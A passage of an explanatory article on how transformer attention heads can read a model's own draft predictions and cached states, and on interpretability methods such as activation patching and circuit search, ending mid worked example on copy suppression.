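# Attention circuits that read a transformer's own predictions and internal states

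## What an attention head can read of the model's own predictions

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. During generation, a separate sampling routine picks one piece according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Inside the network, components called attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another. Much of this information concerns the text itself, such as which name a pronoun refers to, but some heads respond to the model's own unfinished prediction or to traces of its earlier processing.

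Attention heads that read a model's own predictions matter for judging what the model reports about itself. A chatbot may state how sure it is of an answer, or deny writing a sentence that someone else inserted into its turn. Its reply could depend on the internal state it describes or only on the text in its context, and the reply alone does not show which. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's computation from its weights and activations (the numbers it produces while running), can sometimes determine this. Even without experiments, the architecture rules out some possibilities.

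### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Much of this research uses GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, because it is small and public. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix converts each input token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and many thousands in large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention block, which contains the attention heads, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately.

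Neither block overwrites the vector it receives; it adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, which every block reads through a linear projection and writes to by addition. With $x_t^0$ for the embedding at position $t$, the stream after $l$ layers is

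$$x_t^l = x_t^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_t^k + m_t^k\right)$$

where $a_t^k$ and $m_t^k$ are what the attention block and the MLP of layer $k$ wrote there. Whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. (Real models also normalise the vector before each read, which changes nothing in the argument below.)

After the last layer, $L$, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns $x_t^L$ into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, $z_t(v)$ for token $v$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

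$$p_t(v) = \frac{e^{z_t(v)}}{\sum_u e^{z_t(u)}}$$

The output distribution at position $t$ is the full list of probabilities for the next token. The model makes a prediction at every position of its input, including those in a user's prompt, but generation uses only the prediction at the last position.

### One attention head

A head multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$, a key $k_s = W_K x_s$ and a value $v_s = W_V x_s$. To update position $t$, it compares the query there with the key at every position $s$ up to and including $t$. Later positions are off limits, since a model that could look ahead would have nothing to predict. The comparison gives a score, and a softmax over positions turns the scores into attention weights:

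$$\text{score}_{ts} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ts} = \operatorname{softmax}_s(\text{score}_{ts})$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result, $W_O \sum_s A_{ts} v_s$, to the stream at $t$. For example, if $d$ is 64 and the query's dot products with three keys are 16, 0 and 8, dividing by $\sqrt{d} = 8$ gives scores of 2, 0 and 1, and the softmax gives the three values weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

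The four matrices always act in pairs. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ determines which positions the head attends to, and Elhage and colleagues call it the QK circuit (they drop the constant $\sqrt{d}$, which one can fold into $W_Q$). The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from an attended position and how it writes it. To justify treating the two circuits separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once, recording the attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. In a model without MLPs, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

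This separation causes errors in very small models. A single head that helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at". In either case, its OV circuit raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay", so it also makes "keep in bay" more likely. Because of the same separation, when a head handles the model's own prediction, that prediction can affect where the head attends, through the query or the keys, or be the content that the head moves, through the values.

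### Two heads working together

The best-studied example of these parts working together is the induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an early layer attends from each token to the previous one and writes the previous token's identity into the stream, so the position of "sat" also carries the information "preceded by cat". In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "cat" that matches keys carrying this information. It therefore attends to "sat" and raises that token's logit. This requires at least two layers because the induction head's keys depend on what the earlier head wrote.

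Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads as heads that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, attend to the token that followed the current token last time and increase that token's logit. They studied 34 transformers over the course of training and removed heads one at a time in more than 50,000 tests. They claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as a text gets longer. Their evidence for this is causal in small models without MLPs and mostly correlational in large models.

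*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested the removal of induction heads in larger models, though on a synthetic task. Zeroing the output of all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model kept a little of its ability. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had almost no effect. The mechanism also seems simple to learn. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that three dimensions of the parameter space account for its appearance during training in a minimal two-layer setting.

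An induction head shapes the model's prediction, but on this account it doesn't need to read one, because its query and keys encode tokens in the text. Reading a prediction is harder, and the architecture severely limits it.

### Why no head reads the finished distribution

In a transformer with layers numbered from 1 to $L$, a head in layer $l$ at position $t$ computes its query from $x_t^{l-1}$ and its keys and values from $x_s^{l-1}$, for positions $s$ up to $t$. It therefore has access only to what the layers below it have written, both at its own position, where the higher layers have not run yet, and at earlier positions, where during generation they have already run.

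The output distribution at any position depends on $x^L$, but no head reads a state later than $x^{L-1}$. What the last layer writes goes only to the unembedding. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) makes the more general point that in a transformer, "a submodule never looks at its own output".

When a model starts on the tenth token during generation, it has complete results for the other nine, but its first layer can use almost none of them. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist explains in the undated post *information flow in transformers* that this restriction comes from training. In training the whole text is available beforehand, so the hardware can run layer 1 at all positions at once, then layer 2 at all positions, and so on. This parallelism makes large transformers affordable to train, but it works only if layer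 1 at position 10 never needs the output of layer 16 at position 9. Token-by-token generation must compute exactly the same function as the parallel procedure, or the model would run differently from how it was trained, so early layers can't read the finished results during generation either.

The later a head reads a prediction, the more developed the prediction is, but the fewer layers remain to use it. In a 48-layer model, a head in layer 10 reads states that only nine layers have processed, so any guess they contain is crude, but 38 layers remain to use it. A head in layer 47 reads a nearly complete guess, with only one layer left after it. The model therefore cannot perform a long computation on a well-developed prediction, at least within a single pass.

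Fan and colleagues measured how much the restriction lowers accuracy on artificial tasks. Their Feedback Transformer computes keys and values from a memory that mixes all layers, so even the lowest layer at a new position can use the top-level states of earlier positions. The ordinary transformer reached 68% accuracy at tracking a random walk on a small grid, while the Feedback Transformer reached 100%. On simulated programs with three variables, the figures were 33.7% and 99.1%, and increasing the ordinary model from four layers to eight only raised its accuracy to 47.4%.

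In *The Recurrent Transformer*, Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026) relax the rule less drastically. Each layer uses its output to compute the keys and values that later positions read, whereas a standard layer uses its input. A six-layer version with 300 million parameters reached a loss of 2.86 on web text, compared with 2.892 for a standard 24-layer transformer of the same size (lower is better).

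In both designs, some heads read the finished state at earlier positions, so the restriction is specific to the standard transformer, not inherent to attention. Even in these designs, when a head attends to its own position, it cannot use the layer's output there, because that output depends on the result. Oncescu and colleagues avoid this circularity by computing a temporary key and value from the layer's input and discarding them afterwards.

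In a standard transformer, the model's own predictions can affect later computation through three channels: the residual stream at the same position, the keys and values stored at earlier positions, and the sampled token.

### The prediction forming at the same position

Long before the last layer, the residual stream usually contains something like a draft of the prediction. The simplest way to see it is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer as though it were the last, giving $\operatorname{softmax}(W_U x_t^l)$. In GPT-2, the earliest layers often decode to nonsense. Somewhat later, the top guess tends to be a word of the right type, and by the middle of the network the model's final top guess is often among the leading candidates. The drafts can be wrong. For example, when a passage describes GPT-3 as "an aut…", the leading continuation in GPT-2's earlier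 layers makes the word "autoreceptor", and only later layers arrive at "autoregressive".

A head in a late layer forms its query from this same vector, so its attention can depend on the model's current prediction. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes such a head in the eleventh of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers. Its query responds to the token that the earlier layers predict. If a head attends to its own position, its value also carries part of the prediction.

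The main advantage of this channel is that the model has not yet settled on a prediction, so the stream can hold support for several candidates, along with facts about the context that bear on them. However, it lacks everything the remaining layers will add, including any revision of the "autoreceptor" kind.

The head loses more information when it computes its query. In GPT-2 Small, the query has 64 components, too few to convey 50,257 independent probabilities. The query is also a linear projection, taken without the vocabulary softmax. A token's probability depends on the logits of all competing tokens, so a strong push towards "love" could mean that the model predicts it confidently or that it pushes several other tokens strongly too. A head can therefore detect the push towards "love" without having access to its probability. MLPs in between might compute a summary of how concentrated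 the draft prediction is and write it to the residual stream, where a head could read it, but this would have to be tested in each model.

Researchers use the logit lens to unembed a model's intermediate states. The model itself does not do this, and its attention heads process those states with their own matrices, so the lens may not show what a head can read. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributes some of the difficulty to representational drift, meaning that different layers may encode the same feature differently. It proposes training a small correction for each layer, applied before unembedding. A head's matrices are also trained, so a head could read a prediction that the logit lens fails to decode. A clear readout from the lens shows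 that the information is in the residual stream, but not whether any head uses it.

### Predictions cached at earlier positions

Later positions can still access information from the draft at position $t$. During generation, the software stores the keys and values that every head computed at every past position in the KV cache, and heads at later positions attend to them. These keys and values are computed from the states at each layer's input, so they may contain partial predictions, including candidates that the sampler never picked.

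The prediction at position $t$ is for the token at $t+1$, so a head at $t+1$ can attend one step back and read a partly formed prediction of the token at its own position. At every step, the head therefore has access to information for comparing the actual token with the model's prediction, whether a user or the model wrote the token. Attention can also carry confidence in an answer from the position where the model first represents it to a later position where it is relevant to a question.

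Because of the layer rule, cached state leaves out the higher layers' contribution. It is also compressed, since for each position a head has only one key and one value, each perhaps 64 or 128 numbers long, computed without information about what will be useful at later positions. If $W_K$ and $W_V$ discard some aspect of the draft, no later query to that head will recover it.

With fixed weights and no outside interference, the tokens completely determine the cache. The software could discard the cache after each token and recompute it from the text with the same result, though this would take much more computation. Random sampling affects the cache only through the tokens it selects. So in ordinary runs, the cache can differ between two runs only if the text differs, and a model that answers correctly about its earlier state may have inferred the answer from the text.

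Researchers avoid this problem by changing the model's internal state while keeping the words the same. *Latent Introspection* (2026) adds a steering vector, a direction in activation space that represents a concept, while the model processes a fixed first turn of conversation. It removes the vector before a fixed second turn that asks about the injection. The model can then detect the injection only through the altered keys and values from the first turn, because the text is unchanged and the vector is no longer being added.

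That design follows Lindsey's in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), which also applies it to a prefill, text that somebody else places in the model's turn. When Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the model later called it an accident. When he also inserted a vector for "bread" into the activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intended. This result is good evidence that earlier activations can affect what the model says about its output. It does not identify the heads responsible, and Lindsey stresses that the abilities he tested are unreliable.

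### The sampled token

The remaining channel runs outside the network. *N-GRPO* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the software divides the logits by a temperature $\tau$, applies the softmax, samples one token from the resulting distribution, looks up that token's embedding, and feeds it in at the next position. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this procedure discards the distribution itself.

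Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia and, to keep the arithmetic simple, has a vocabulary of only four cities. In an uncertain case, the logits are 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0.69. In a confident case, nearly all the probability falls on one city. The temperature is 1 in both cases.

| Token | Probability, unsure case | Probability, sure case |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.01 |
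| Melbourne | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| Perth | 0.125 | 0.01 |

Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$, measures how spread out such a distribution is. *Lapras* (2026) uses it with the logit lens to measure how strongly a hidden state favors one token. The entropy is 1.75 bits in the unsure case and 0.24 bits in the sure one. The sampler draws "Canberra" half the time in the unsure case and nearly always in the sure one, but the next position receives the same embedding either way. That embedding doesn't show whether "Canberra" was nearly certain or only half likely, or that "Sydney" was the runner-up. If the sampler draws "Sydney" instead, the input is identical to what the model would get if a user had typed "Sydney". The embedding doesn't record the temperature either, because temperature is applied only after the last layer.

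The output token preserves the result of the whole stack. The last layer's contribution can get back into the network only through this token, which enters at the bottom and can be processed by every layer. This is why writing out intermediate steps helps with problems that are too long for a single pass. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes this chain-of-thought reasoning as a process in which each step collapses into a token that the model then rereads as ordinary text. Any head at a later position can read that token, but it can recover the uncertainty behind the prediction only from the cache.

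Some systems alter this channel on purpose. Zhuang and colleagues feed back a weighted blend of token embeddings, with weights

$$w_i = \frac{H_n\, p_i + (\beta + 1 - H_n)\, y_i}{\beta + 1}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others, $H_n$ is the entropy divided by its maximum, and $\beta$ is a setting. In the unsure case above, with $\beta = 1$ and "Canberra" sampled, $H_n$ is 0.875. The blend is then 78% Canberra, 11% Sydney and about 5.5% each of Melbourne and Perth, so some of the doubt gets through.

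Across four models and four benchmarks, the method always matched or beat ordinary sampling, with a modest average gain of 1.8 percentage points. On two of the benchmarks, the comparison uses each method's best configuration, which favours the one with an extra setting to tune. A simpler variant that feeds back only the distribution, with no extra weight on the sampled token, often hurt performance. QwQ-32B, for example, fell from 76.3% to 53.4% on a coding benchmark. A model trained on single tokens evidently cannot process an arbitrary mixture of them.

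Coconut, the other well-known exception, doesn't choose a token. *The Weight of Silence* explains that it feeds the last layer's hidden state back as the next input embedding. The layer-and-position argument needs amending for such models, because a finished state re-enters the stack. The embedding-blending method also preserves some of the information that sampling discards. Standard generation neither feeds back the final hidden state nor blends embeddings.

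### What counts as self-referential

A computation is self-referential, in a purely functional sense, if its input includes the model's own prediction, internal state or earlier output, and if it uses that input as information about the model. Without the second condition, almost every late head would qualify, because the residual stream in late layers nearly always contains a draft prediction. An induction head that copies a phrase from the model's previous answer would also qualify, even though it would treat a phrase from the user the same way. A fair test is to hold the text fixed, change the prediction or the stored state, and see whether the component's behaviour changes accordingly.

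Lindsey uses a narrower notion, introspective awareness, which concerns what a model reports about itself. Two of his criteria help sort the channels. Grounding requires that the report depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. Internality requires that this influence not pass through the model's sampled outputs. A model that infers its fixation on a topic by rereading its last few sentences fails the internality criterion, but its computation is still self-referential in the functional sense, through the sampled tokens. A head that lowers the current guess is also self-referential, although it produces no report. Neither notion implies anything about whether the model has experiences, a question Lindsey leaves aside.

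When a prompt asks a model to reflect on itself or check its answer, the model becomes a topic of the text, but it can respond without reading any internal state. Self-referential computation uses the model's own activations or outputs as data while the weights stay fixed, unlike a network that rewrites its own weights and so changes the function it computes.

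## Finding the heads responsible for a behaviour

A transformer's architecture limits what its attention heads can read, but only experiments can show which heads read the model's own predictions or stored states. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads to test, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024.

An easy way to start is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations at one place in the network. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, could decode whether an answer was correct even from token positions where altering the activations had no effect on the model's stated confidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, also urge caution about what to infer from the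 mere presence of information. Researchers therefore intervene by changing one part of the computation and measuring what happens to the output.

### The indirect-object task

In the classic worked example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

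The effect of an intervention can be measured by the change in the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. GPT-2 Small averaged a difference of 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and it preferred the correct name in 99.3% of sentences. However, the metric ignores every other token, and the average probability of the correct name was only 49%.

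### Direct logit attribution

Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so the final logits are a sum with one term for each component. Let $h_i$ be the output of head $i$ at the last position, and let $w_v$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token $v$. The head's direct contribution to the logit difference is

$$(w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}) \cdot h_i$$

If a head's output adds 2.0 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.5 to that of "John", it contributes 1.5. This method, direct logit attribution, changes nothing in the run and only does arithmetic on recorded activations. (The normalisation before the unembedding rescales all the terms, which makes the raw products approximate.)

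A large value shows that the head itself pushes the output towards one token, but not why. The method misses any head that works by influencing other heads. It can also select too many components. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) applies it to a transformer that fits formulas to data and reports that the resulting circuits were consistently larger than those from patching, although the cut-off for including a component was arbitrary.

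### Mean ablation

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a head. The simplest version sets the head's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the head's usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they replaced each output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant.

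The choice of reference set therefore matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over sentences with three unrelated names. Had they used the original sentences, all of which repeat a name, the averaged outputs would still have contained the information that a name was repeated. They also averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve grammatical information.

If ablating a head lowers the logit difference, the head supplied a signal that varies across inputs and that the rest of the model did not replace. The head may still matter if the logit difference doesn't fall, because other heads can compensate.

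### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement value from another run instead of an average. It requires two prompts of the same length that differ in the feature of interest. In the example, the corrupted prompt could have "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so that the correct answer becomes "John". The procedure has three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record its activations.
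2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as a head's output at one position, with its value from the clean run. Everything after that point is recomputed.

The recovery score shows how much of the original behaviour comes back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

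If the logit difference (always "Mary" minus "John") is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the score is $(1 - (-1))/(3 - (-1)) = 0.5$, which means the replaced activation restores half the gap. A score can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and the scores of separate components don't have to add up to 1.

A high score shows that the activation carries enough information to move the output back toward the clean result, given everything else in the corrupted run. Researchers can also do the reverse and put a corrupted activation into a clean run. A large drop then shows that the clean run depended on that activation.

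The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts in the example contain two names, one of them repeated, so a head that only signals "some name is repeated" scores zero even if the model's answer depends on it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *MIB* that if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment studies how the model chooses between the right name and a random one.

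### Path patching

Patching a head affects everything downstream of it, so a high score doesn't show whether the head acts on the output directly. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to limit where the change can go. They take a head's output from a run with three unrelated names and let it reach only chosen receivers in the original run, such as the logits or the queries of particular later heads. The change can travel through the residual stream and the MLPs, but the other attention heads on the way keep their original outputs. After the receivers, the model computes as usual. A change in the logit difference is then evidence that the head affects the output through that route.

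With the logits as receivers, only a few heads mattered. Replacing the outputs of the name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), lowered the logit difference. These heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the indirect object, and they copy what they attend to. To check the copying from the weights, the team passed name tokens through each name mover's OV circuit and the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

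The same intervention on heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge and so avoid large losses when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues later explained head 10.7 as copy suppression.

The team then worked backwards, with the name movers' queries as receivers, and found four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8, where S stands for the subject, John. These heads attend to the second "John" and write information that steers the name movers away from that name, mostly by marking the position of its first occurrence. Earlier in the circuit, duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect the repetition at the second "John", and previous-token heads provide input to the induction heads.

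The full circuit has 26 heads and keeps 87% of the model's logit difference when every other head is mean-ablated. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, as the circuit suggests, an extra mention of Mary should cause more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%.

The circuit is incomplete, though. Removing all the name movers together lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compares the resulting logit differences. In the worst cases found by a search, the two differed by as much as 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56.

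Path patching alone also does not show what the negative heads respond to. Head 10.7 might attend to "Mary" because of the text, or because the name movers in layer 9 have already made "Mary" the leading prediction. Replacing the names changes both the text and the prediction, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Attention blocking

Attention blocking tests whether information flows between two positions. The researcher sets the attention score from position $t$ to position $s$ to minus infinity before the softmax, so $s$ gets zero weight and the remaining weights rise to sum to 1. The block usually covers all heads in a range of layers, so the result doesn't identify individual heads. If the output changes more than it does after a control block, information was flowing directly from $s$ to $t$ in those layers.

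If blocking an attention connection changes nothing, the information may have travelled through other positions. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a question and its own earlier answer and had it rate its confidence. They suspected that the last position of the prompt, where the model produces the rating, retrieves information from the line break after the answer. Blocking this connection had no effect when more than a hundred tokens separated the two positions. With a much shorter prompt, blocking it changed up to about 21% of the ratings, compared with roughly 10% for a block on a neighbouring position. The tokens between the two positions in the longer prompt had probably relayed the information.

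### Automated search

Wang's team found their circuit by hand. Automated methods treat the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. They search for a small subgraph that preserves a behaviour. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction* states the aim as an optimisation problem, with $|C|$ for the size of the circuit, $\phi(C)$ for how well it preserves the behaviour, and $\theta$ for the minimum acceptable level, as *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) writes it:

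$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} |C| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi(C) \ge \theta$$

ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the manual procedure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the algorithm as repeatedly removing the edges whose patching least affects the output. ACDC is slow because the number of runs grows with the number of edges.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For an activation $a$ and a metric $m$, it uses the linear approximation

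$$m(a_{\text{corrupted}}) - m(a_{\text{clean}}) \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation. The gradient-based approximation fails when the metric responds non-linearly. Suppose a component raises the metric one for one until its activation reaches 1 and has no effect beyond that. If the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, the true change is −1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated change is zero. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. With points at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, only the first has a gradient of 1, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2 × −3 = −0.6. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction instead.

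Edge pruning trains a mask over the graph, giving each edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its normal signal passes. Training rewards preserving the model's output and closing edges. *MechRL* (2026) replaces the mask with a reinforcement-learning policy that removes edges one at a time. One policy, trained on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 Small, also found a faithful circuit for a behaviour outside its training set.

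A mask can also select a fixed number of heads together. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used one to find heads that affect whether a model reports a change to its activations. Each head gets a learned score $s$, and the $k$ heads with the highest scores are patched. This all-or-nothing choice has no useful gradient, so they define the mask as

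$$m = \text{hard}(s) + s - \text{stopgrad}(s)$$

Here $\text{hard}(s)$ is 1 for the selected heads and 0 for the rest, and stopgrad marks a term that training treats as a constant. The last two terms cancel, so the model runs with an exact selection. The gradient still passes through the middle term, so training can adjust the scores.

Joint selection helps when heads duplicate one another. If either of two heads can do a job alone, removing one has no effect, so a test of single heads scores both as zero. Searching with a mask can reveal the effect of removing both. But a search that optimises for an effect will tend to find an effect, and patching many heads at once can change the output regardless of which heads are chosen. Zou and colleagues therefore compared their selection with random sets of the same size from the same layers, and tested it on concepts and tokens not used in training.

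### How the search methods compare

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on four tasks, including the indirect-object task, and four language models. They measure the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. Because larger circuits tend to score higher, the benchmark measures faithfulness at many sizes. One summary, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the resulting curve and rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. It also counts parts that work against the right answer, such as negative name movers, so it suits the study of such heads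 better.

The table gives some of the distances Mueller and colleagues report (lower is better). The last column comes from a model they trained to contain a known circuit, and shows how well each method ranks the true edges above the others (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance).

| Method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
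| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| The same with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs did best on average. Exact patching often did worse than its approximation. It was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. It also tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges are removed together. Methods that score whole components did badly, partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing edges toward the circuit's size. Their scores are therefore weak evidence against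 searching for heads.

In a later contest on the same benchmark, three teams entered eight methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from averaging the scores of several methods and from dropping edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data. The best method depended on the metric.

The closest thing to a successor in 2026 is the benchmark introduced in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which tests how well AI agents explain what a circuit's components do, instead of testing how well a circuit is located. Famous circuits make poor tests for such agents because a model may recite them from memory, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows with GPT-5 and the indirect-object circuit. GPT-5's recitation also wrongly attributes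 the work to Anthropic, although Wang's team was at Redwood Research and Berkeley, and describes the S-inhibition heads as lowering John's logit directly, when they actually redirect the name movers' attention.

A good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a circuit is a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A circuit found on arithmetic scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.04 on indirect objects, so the two tasks evidently rely on different parts of the model. But a circuit found on an even mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 and 0.84, respectively. Somebody who didn't know that the data mixed two tasks could easily mistake this circuit for a single mechanism. Scores also depend on the ablation used, and according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), changing it can reverse the ranking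 of methods.

### Telling internal access from rereading

Most of the experiments above compare runs on different texts. This works for the indirect-object task, where the text is what matters, but for self-referential computation it doesn't show whether a head reads the words or the model's internal state. Four other experimental designs help to distinguish these two possibilities.

The most direct test is Lindsey's, which keeps the text fixed and alters an activation, so rereading the prompt can't explain a change in the answer. Zou and colleagues show the model ten labelled tokens, add a concept vector at one of them or at none, and ask which position changed. They score only the first token of the answer, so the model rereading its own reply can't explain the result either.

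Zou and colleagues also injected random directions of the same strength to test whether the models respond to any disturbance. The three models named the right position in 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of these trials, compared with averages of 44% to 66% for concept vectors. This rules out a detector that responds to every large disturbance. It is weaker evidence that the models respond to concepts in general, because the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials but had not filtered the random directions.

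Blocking attention to the text tests whether the model computes its report afresh when asked. When Kumaran and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the question and the answer, about 10% of the confidence ratings changed, no more than after the control block. This makes it unlikely that the last position computes confidence by attending directly to those words. It could still use them indirectly through the tokens in between, although the shorter prompt in this study leaves less room for that. The stored information may also have come from the text, since an earlier position could have attended to the words and stored a summary.

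In a swap experiment, researchers move a stored state from one run to another. Kumaran and colleagues took the activation at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted it at the same place after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same, and the opposite swap raised it. Inserting any foreign activation could disturb the model, so they also swapped states between answers with similar confidence, and those swaps did not produce the same directional shifts. This rules out general disruption as the explanation and shows that the rating depends on the stored state as well as on the words. The state might still encode something that correlates with confidence, such as how obscure the question is.

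The remaining design gives the same text to another model. If the second model predicts the first one's answers or errors equally well, the text alone could explain the first model's success. Zou and colleagues cite an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than an equally trained observer did. If the observer is equally capable, this advantage is evidence against the view that the models only inferred their behaviour from publicly available text. It doesn't show that they read a stored state, because a model may arrive at the same answer again by running its own weights on the same question.

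## Heads that lower the model's current guess

Path patching on the indirect-object task did not establish whether head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small (L10H7) responds to the text or to the model's developing prediction. McDougall and colleagues studied the head on OpenWebText, a public replication of GPT-2's training data, and found that its main role there is what they call copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the context, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit.

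The term "negative heads" refers to heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens. These include the negative name movers of the indirect-object circuit and anti-induction heads, which Olsson's team noticed while studying induction. In a text that has already mentioned "Barack Obama", an anti-induction head at the next "Barack" attends to the earlier "Obama" and lowers that token's logit, whereas an induction head would raise it.

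### A worked example

The text "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war", but GPT-2 Small's earlier layers strongly predict "love", copied from two words back. To use invented numbers, suppose there are only three candidates, with logits of 3 for "love", 2 for "war" and 0 for "peace" just before head L10H7 runs. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

The head's query at "and" carries the push towards "love", so it matches the key at the position of "love". Let that score be 3 and the scores of the other four context tokens 0 (counting "All's" as one token). The attention on "love" is then

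$$A = \frac{e^3}{e^3 + 4} = 0.83$$

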